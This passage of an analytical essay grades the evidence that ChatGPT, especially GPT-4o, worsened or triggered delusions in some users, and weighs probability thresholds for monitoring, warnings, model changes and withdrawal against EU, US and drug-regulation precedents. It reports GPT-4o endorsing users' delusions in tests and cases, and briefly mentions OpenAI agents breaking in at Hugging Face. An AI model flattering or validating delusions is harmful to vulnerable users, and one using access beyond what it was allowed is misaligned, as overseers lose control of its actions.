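| Imprecision | Already at the bottom: no estimate of effect | No further downgrade: already at the bottom |
| Publication bias | Already at the bottom: dramatic cases attract attention | No strong reason to suspect it |
| Upgrading | Not allowed after a downgrade for risk of bias | None |
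| **Final rating** | **Very low** | **Very low** |

The downgrade for inconsistency is the most debatable step. The two trials used different topics and different comparison chatbots, so a reasonable rater could decide that these differences explain the inconsistent results and leave the rating at low instead of very low. The conclusion would then be, in GRADE's wording, that ChatGPT "may" worsen delusions. Neither rating is evidence that ChatGPT is harmless.

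The likelihood can be higher than the GRADE rating might suggest, because ICD 203 lets an analyst use evidence that GRADE leaves out, such as chat logs and tests of model behaviour. The claim is also modest, since it requires harm to only some of hundreds of millions of users and would be true even if that harm were very rare.

Counting cases can overstate the likelihood of harm when the cases could all be false for the same reason. Suppose that 50 cases each have a 5% chance of being genuine. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one case was genuine would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. But if chatbots cannot cause delusions at all, all 50 cases are false. In the extreme case, where the cases are either all genuine or all false, the probability that at least one is genuine is still only 5%. Treating such cases as independent is the same error as counting copies of one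 report, even though the cases involve 50 different people.

A better argument for worsening is that each step is plausible and has some evidence. GPT-4o endorsed delusions, some users talked to it for hours when they should have been asleep, and psychiatric staff in Denmark and Tennessee recorded patients who seemed to get worse. Doctors who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis often accept that they may worsen it. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who treated Ms A in San Francisco, suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot may make an episode worse or bring it on earlier.

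New delusions are a harder case. Sarma considers it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure. But a chatbot still causes an illness if it triggers psychosis in a vulnerable person who would otherwise have stayed well. Chatbots have so many users that this has more likely than not happened to somebody.

> ChatGPT very likely (80–95%) worsened delusions in some users and likely (55–80%) caused delusions in some users who would otherwise have stayed well that year. Confidence is moderate for worsening because psychiatric staff in two countries recorded such cases in ordinary care. Confidence is low for new delusions because that judgement depends on a few cases with other possible causes.

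A rater who gave more weight to Sarma's other explanation, that heavy chatbot use is only a symptom, might put worsening at 60% and new delusions at 30%. Østergaard, who thinks the Danish case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, would presumably put both above 80%.

A trial that measured relapses could change the rating most. If patients given a chatbot that questions unusual beliefs relapsed clearly less often than the other patients, the certainty that ordinary chatbots worsen delusions could rise to moderate or high. If a large trial found no difference, the estimated likelihood of worsening should fall well below 80%. For new delusions, the most useful study would check people for early symptoms before they began using a chatbot and then follow them for a year or more.

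The question about GPT-4o in particular needs a comparison with another model. GRADE cannot be applied here because no published study has compared how often people become deluded with each version. The behaviour tests give different results for the size of the gap. *DelusionEval* found "delusional" behaviour about three times as often in GPT-4o as in GPT-5.4. In the test with psychotic prompts, the confidence intervals for all three versions of ChatGPT overlapped, although that test used GPT-5 as it was in August 2025.

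> GPT-4o likely (55–80%) worsened delusions in more users than GPT-5.4 would have if the same people had used it. Confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on the assumption that a model that endorses delusions less often also does less harm.

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update could resolve much of this uncertainty. If the company assigned users at random and those who got the update showed clearly more signs of delusion, the likelihood would rise above 80%. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the update lasted only a few days.

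### One man's illness

The best candidate for specific causation is the Danish man who thought he could predict the stock market, because psychiatric history, drugs and lost sleep are all poor explanations for his illness. The main rival explanation is a first manic episode brought on by stress.

GRADE suits this claim badly because it rates evidence about groups, and this claim is about one man. A panel that used it anyway would start the case at low, as an observational study, and lower it to very low because there is no comparison. Inconsistency cannot arise with only one case, and the evidence is direct because it is about the man himself. Imprecision would also count against the case because it covers only one person, and publication bias would because his psychiatrists chose to write about him, but very low is already the lowest rating.

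We can estimate how likely the claim is by splitting it in two. ChatGPT cannot have caused this man's delusions unless it can cause new delusions in somebody, so the specific claim cannot be more likely than the general one. Suppose the general claim is 70% likely. If it is true, this man is a strong candidate, and a 65% chance that he is a genuine case seems reasonable. Multiplying the two gives about a 46% chance that ChatGPT caused his delusions.

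> There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that the man would have avoided his manic episode that year without ChatGPT. Confidence in this judgement is low because stress could also have caused the episode and nobody can observe how he would have fared otherwise.

His psychiatrists know him far better than any outside rater, and they think he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. A rater who trusted their assessment could defend 75%, but to be consistent would also have to put the general claim at 75% or more.

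A dated diary entry or message showing that he had grandiose ideas before the intense conversations began would cut the likelihood sharply, probably to below 20%. A second manic episode with no chatbot involved would also lower it, because it would suggest an underlying bipolar illness that might have appeared that year anyway. If he stayed well for ten years, the likelihood would rise only slightly, since some people have a single episode for other reasons.

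### The rate of harm

Estimates of the rate differ by a factor of more than 700. A few hundred published reports among 900 million weekly users come to less than one per million. That is surely too low, because most cases never reach a researcher. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is 700 per million, but it includes everyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

The studies don't use a common definition of what to count. In *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized*, Chereches (2026) found six competing ways of framing AI psychosis and nine names for it, but no working case definition and no estimate of how common it is. Without a shared definition, two hospitals could treat identical patients and report different rates.

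The evidence starts at low because it is observational. It loses a level for risk of bias because OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates and, as Psychiatric News points out, the Vanderbilt team classified patients with a rating system that nobody had clinically validated. That makes it very low, the lowest grade, so the other problems cannot reduce it further. OpenAI's and Vanderbilt's figures are both indirect, since neither measures harm among ordinary users, and they count such different things that it makes little sense to call them inconsistent. Publication bias is a concern because OpenAI decides what to release. Imprecision is the least serious problem. With 28 patients out of 215,712, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 9 to 19 per 100,000.

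A reasonable rater could start higher. GRADE guidance on prognosis lets observational studies start at high when the question is only how often something happens, because that needs no comparison group. The share of Vanderbilt's patients whose notes describe psychosis involving a chatbot could start at high on that basis. It would lose one level because the rating system was unvalidated and another because cases were missed when staff did not ask about chatbots, and so end at low. But a rate of harm has to leave out patients who would have been just as ill without a chatbot, and that requires a comparison.

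> ChatGPT is very unlikely (5–20%) to cause or worsen delusions in as many as 0.07% of its users in a given week. Confidence in this judgement is low because OpenAI has not published how many cases its detector misses or how many of its alarms are false.

The detector could be missing most of the people who are ill, so the likelihood isn't lower. An independent audit would raise the likelihood if it found many missed cases and lower it if it found mostly false alarms. The audit wouldn't show how many of the people who are ill ChatGPT had harmed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to different models and count the confirmed cases in each group, which would at least measure how much more harm one model does than another.

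## How certain one must be before acting

The evidence that ChatGPT causes or worsens delusions has a GRADE rating of very low, yet ChatGPT has very likely worsened some users' delusions. Someone who notices only the rating may find this argument persuasive:

1. The evidence of harm is of low certainty.
2. Companies and regulators should act only on evidence of high certainty.
3. So they should do nothing yet.

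The first premise is correct. The second is popular in AI policy, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of it. Jacob Helberg, for example, saw no need for new policy on AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take the milder position that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal measures on weaker evidence.

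The second premise is false as a general rule. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could kill them. A WHO panel strongly recommended against certain covid-19 antibodies based on laboratory results and very indirect trials. The premise also can't be applied consistently, because keeping a model on the market is a decision too, and the evidence that ChatGPT is safe for people prone to psychosis is no better than the evidence that it harms them. If every decision required high certainty, OpenAI could neither withdraw a model nor release one.

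It is reasonable to require more justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. That is a reason to count lost freedom against a restriction, but it doesn't apply to steps that restrict nobody, such as counting how often a model endorses delusions.

Low certainty that a chatbot causes harm isn't evidence that it's safe, because a chatbot that nobody has studied may still be dangerous. A study that finds no harm is evidence of safety only if it would probably have detected the harm, and the trials of chatbots so far were too small and too short for that.

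People can also keep demanding more evidence when there is already enough. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". By then, the evidence on lung cancer would have received GRADE's highest rating. Casper and colleagues describe such demands as part of a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries have used to put off regulation. But an argument isn't wrong because a company profits from it, and some people who ask for better evidence sincerely want it.

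### Precaution and its costs

The opposite argument starts from the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, a lack of scientific proof is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. Under its strong form, a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, gives the principle an "important role" where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

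The mild form is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify which action to take. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected to the strong form because restrictions can be dangerous too. The Danish patient notes, for instance, included 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive. If a regulator had to prove that taking chatbots away from those 32 was safe, the strong principle would forbid the restriction as well as the product.

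Even a truthful warning can do harm. In October 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. That meant only about one extra case a year for every 7,000 women, but many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate there were 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The regulators would have done better to give the absolute risk.

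Weak signals are also common. Controlled studies had supported only three of the 63 suspected drug reactions that Loke followed up, mainly because hardly anyone had tested the rest. A company that withdrew a product at every such suspicion would soon have no products left, so it needs a way to decide which suspicions justify which actions.

### The probability at which action pays

Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the harm is real, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. If the probability that the harm is real is *p*, the action averts *pL* on average. It pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

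*p* > *C* / *L*.

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is right is above 5%. Imagine 100 suspicions, each with a 5% chance of being right. Acting on all of them costs 100. About five will be right, and acting on those averts a loss of 5 × 20 = 100. The company therefore breaks even, so acting on all of them was not a mistake, even though about 95 of the actions were needless.

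In this rule, *L* is only the loss that the action averts, though people can easily enter the whole harm by mistake. If a warning prevents a tenth of the harm, *L* is that tenth.

The probability also has to match the size of the loss. ChatGPT very likely worsened delusions in some users, but that would be true even if it had harmed only five people. If *L* assumes 50,000 victims, *p* has to be the probability that there are about 50,000, which is lower. When the size is uncertain, it is better to average over several possibilities. For instance, an action might have a 60% chance of averting nothing, a 30% chance of averting a loss of 5 and a 10% chance of averting a loss of 100. The average loss averted is 11.5, of which 10 comes from the least likely possibility. An analyst who considered only the most likely outcome, in which the action averts nothing, would reject even an action with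 very minor drawbacks.

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If a company pays the full cost of an action but would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold in the first example is 50%, while society's is still 5%. When the probability of harm is between those two figures, an honest company that looks after its own interests won't act, even though it should. This is a good argument for having a regulator.

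Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from superhuman AI because there are no past cases to calibrate it. Their objection applies to some extent to delusions too, since the likelihoods in a grading are partly guesses. But a rough range is often enough to decide whether to act. If reasonable raters' estimates of the probability of harm range from 30% to 90%, they can all agree on an action with a threshold of 5%, even if they still disagree about one with a threshold of 60%.

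### A ladder of actions

This example applies the rule to five possible responses to a suspicion that a chatbot worsens delusions. The numbers for downsides and losses are invented, on a scale where the total harm, if real, is 100.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted if the harm is real | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and monitoring | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Warning | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Change to the model | 3 | 60 | 5% |
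| Age limit | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Withdrawal | 60 | 80 | 75% |

Monitoring is valuable because it leads to better decisions later, though it prevents no harm by itself. It requires so few resources that a slight suspicion justifies it. The main downside for users is a loss of privacy, since a person or an automated system has to examine their conversations about their mental health.

Casper and colleagues would place monitoring under "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, rather than "substantive" regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. They argue that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. Their 15 process measures include registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They answer the objection that information gathered this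 way will lead to stricter rules by saying that it will do so only if it persuades policymakers, which is the proper role of evidence.

A company may prefer not to look for evidence of harm, however. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help a plaintiff. OpenAI, with dozens of lawsuits pending, has the same reason to avoid writing down what it finds. Regulators therefore shouldn't count on voluntary monitoring, even where it is cheap.

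In the table, changing the model is justified at a lower probability than adding a warning, although it has greater drawbacks. This is because a warning works only if the user heeds it, and someone who believes that ChatGPT has chosen them for a mission will probably ignore small print. A change to the model reaches users whether they cooperate or not, but it can also upset them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers within days.

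An age limit is a weak response to delusion because most known cases involve adults, including the Danish man, Ms A in San Francisco and the Canadian Allan Brooks. It would also exclude teenagers who benefit and require adults to prove their age. The case for an age limit is stronger if the harm is teenage suicide, because the limit would prevent more of it.

In the table, withdrawal averts 80 rather than 100 because some users would move to another chatbot. On its own, it is worthwhile if the harm is probable enough. But if the company has already averted 60 by changing the model, withdrawal would avert only another 20 at a cost of 60, and would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. Anyone who proposes a drastic step should compare it with the best milder step, not with doing nothing.

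How much users lose when a product is withdrawn also depends on what replaces it. Removing ChatGPT would deprive hundreds of millions of people of something they use every week. When OpenAI removed only GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, most users lost very little because they already used newer models, so even low confidence that the newer models do less harm was enough to justify the removal.

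### Reversible steps and the price of waiting

Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit a month and prevents a loss of 4 units a month if the harm is real. The product will be on sale for 100 months, and a study will settle whether the harm is real after six months.

If the company can lift the restriction when the results arrive in six months, it loses only 6 by acting now and prevents an expected 24*p* of harm during the wait. It should therefore act now if *p* is above 25%.

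If the restriction is permanent, acting now costs 100 and averts 400*p*. Waiting for the study lets the company act only if the harm is real, in which case it gains 3 in each of the remaining 94 months. That is worth 282*p*. Acting now is better only if

400*p* − 100 > 282*p*,

which requires *p* to be above 85%. The monthly costs and benefits are identical, but the permanent restriction needs a far higher probability because it gives up the chance to learn.

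The same reasoning applies to releases. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update. It should want better evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights, because it can't take them back once people have downloaded them. A death or a lasting illness can't be undone either, which is a reason to enter a large figure for *L*.

Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is coming and could change the decision. In the example, a company that thought the harm 50% likely would save 6 by delaying the reversible restriction by six months, but its users would suffer an average loss of 12, so it should act at once. If nobody is running the study, as with most of Loke's suspected drug reactions, more people will be harmed during the six months and the evidence will be no better.

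A company can sometimes test a fix while rolling it out. If it suspects that a model worsens delusions, it could give a less sycophantic version to a randomly chosen half of its users for a month before giving it to the rest. Half the users get any benefit immediately, and comparing the two groups shows whether the new version reduces the harm. This is defensible while the harm is in real doubt, but not once the company has good reason to think the old version is dangerous.

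### Thresholds already in force

Laws seldom put a percentage on the evidence they require, but they do set different standards for different actions:

| Rule | What it leads to | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, after a death | Report to the authorities | A suspected causal link |
| EU AI Act, other serious incidents | Report to the authorities | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood" |
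| US drug label, adverse reactions | Entry in a list | "Some basis to believe" in a causal link |
| US drug label, warning | Prominent advice to doctors | "Reasonable evidence" of a causal association |
| US drug label, contraindication | Advice not to use the drug in a given situation | A well-established causal link, and a risk that outweighs any benefit |
| US civil court | Damages | Causation more likely than not |

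The certainty required mostly rises with the burden the action imposes, as the rule predicts. Filing an incident report means some paperwork for a company and possibly an investigation. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission describes incident reports as an early-warning system, and they couldn't serve that purpose if companies had to prove the cause first.

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A developer that suspects a bad update should therefore save a copy of the updated version and its logs before replacing it.

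Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 but probably has little practical effect yet. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Ordinary conversation with ChatGPT also isn't on the high-risk list.

A separate part of the Act matters more for ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives one way to comply and covers serious harm to a person's mental health. Companies that follow the code have to report such harm within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies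 also have to look for incidents in press reports, social media and research papers.

On a natural reading, several of the published cases of delusion, including the Danish man's, would meet the "reasonable likelihood" standard, because a roughly even chance of causation is surely a reasonable likelihood. But the term has no agreed percentage, and a company could argue that one man's mania under stress does not meet it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, note that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and argue that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

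American drug labels are a closer parallel to the ladder, because one agency applies three standards to the same product. Under FDA (2008), a label lists an adverse reaction if there is "some basis to believe" the drug causes it, but a warning needs "reasonable evidence" that it does. *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) adds that a warning doesn't require definitive proof of the cause. Drug companies should consider much the same things as a doctor judging a single case, such as timing and rechallenge, and also how often people report the reaction. They can also warn of a reaction that nobody has seen, if what they know about the drug makes it likely.

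By those criteria, a warning that chatbots may worsen delusions would probably qualify, even though there is no clean rechallenge and no trial has measured delusions. There are many reports, the timing fits in several of them, and GPT-4o endorsed delusions in tests. A contraindication, such as telling everyone with schizophrenia never to use a chatbot, would not qualify, because the causal link isn't well established and some patients seem to benefit. The FDA also advises against vague phrases such as "use with caution". A useful chatbot warning would name the people at risk and the signs to watch for, such as sleepless nights spent talking to the chatbot.

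The FDA proposed to let companies add a warning without prior approval only if they had evidence of a causal association. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that a voluntary warning should require weaker evidence than a compulsory one, because otherwise doctors would learn of hazards later. The rule of *C* over *L* partly supports this, since a company that wants to warn its customers has presumably judged the warning worth its cost. But too many warnings would make people ignore the important ones.

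A civil court's threshold has a different logic. A verdict looks back at one injury, and a mistake can go either way. If wrongly making a company pay costs *A* and wrongly sending an injured person away costs *B*, the average loss is smallest when the court finds for the plaintiff at any probability above

*A* / (*A* + *B*).

If acting against a harmless model is as bad as failing to act against a harmful one, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of harm, which is the civil standard of proof. That threshold does not apply to deciding whether to monitor a model or add a warning, because the two mistakes are then far from equally bad.

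### State laws on frontier models and companion chatbots

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them that September with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

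Both laws target disasters. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause a billion dollars in damage. Thousands of separate cases of delusion could together do more harm than that without ever becoming reportable.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Washington State passed its own in 2026. Operators in New York and California must have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and must tell people that they are talking to a machine. In California, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

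None of these duties depends on evidence that a particular chatbot has hurt anyone. The legislators decided in advance that the steps were a small enough burden to require of every operator. That reasoning is sound for the crisis plans and annual reports, but more doubtful for the reminders, because there is little evidence that they help. If the reminders avert no harm, *L* is zero, and no probability of harm can justify even a small burden. A company could easily test whether they help by varying them at random.

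### Drugs withdrawn on case reports

Drug regulators have often taken their most drastic step, withdrawing a drug, on weak evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), the best evidence was case reports or something similarly weak. Randomised trials or systematic reviews were available for only 33.

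The proportion of withdrawn drugs for which case reports were the best evidence has fallen over time. It was 85% for drugs that went on sale in the 1950s, 64% for those from the 1990s and 35% for those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

These figures show that regulators sometimes act without trials. They don't show that the regulators were right, because Onakpoya and colleagues did not check which suspicions later proved correct, and they left out every suspicion that did not lead to a withdrawal. Regulators also disagreed with one another. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold elsewhere, since the researchers had no data on where each drug was approved.

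Withdrawals based on weak evidence were still slow. The median delay between the first report of an adverse reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators consider temporary suspensions or restrictions, and that formal studies start sooner.

Restricting a harmful drug, rather than banning it forever, can preserve its beneficial uses, as happened with thalidomide. Its German maker withdrew the sedative in November 1961, after doctors reported severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. The reports were correct, and waiting for a trial would have been indefensible. Within a few years, a doctor found that the drug worked against a painful complication of leprosy, and in the 1990s researchers found that it also worked against a bone marrow cancer. The FDA eventually approved it for both, with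 strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.
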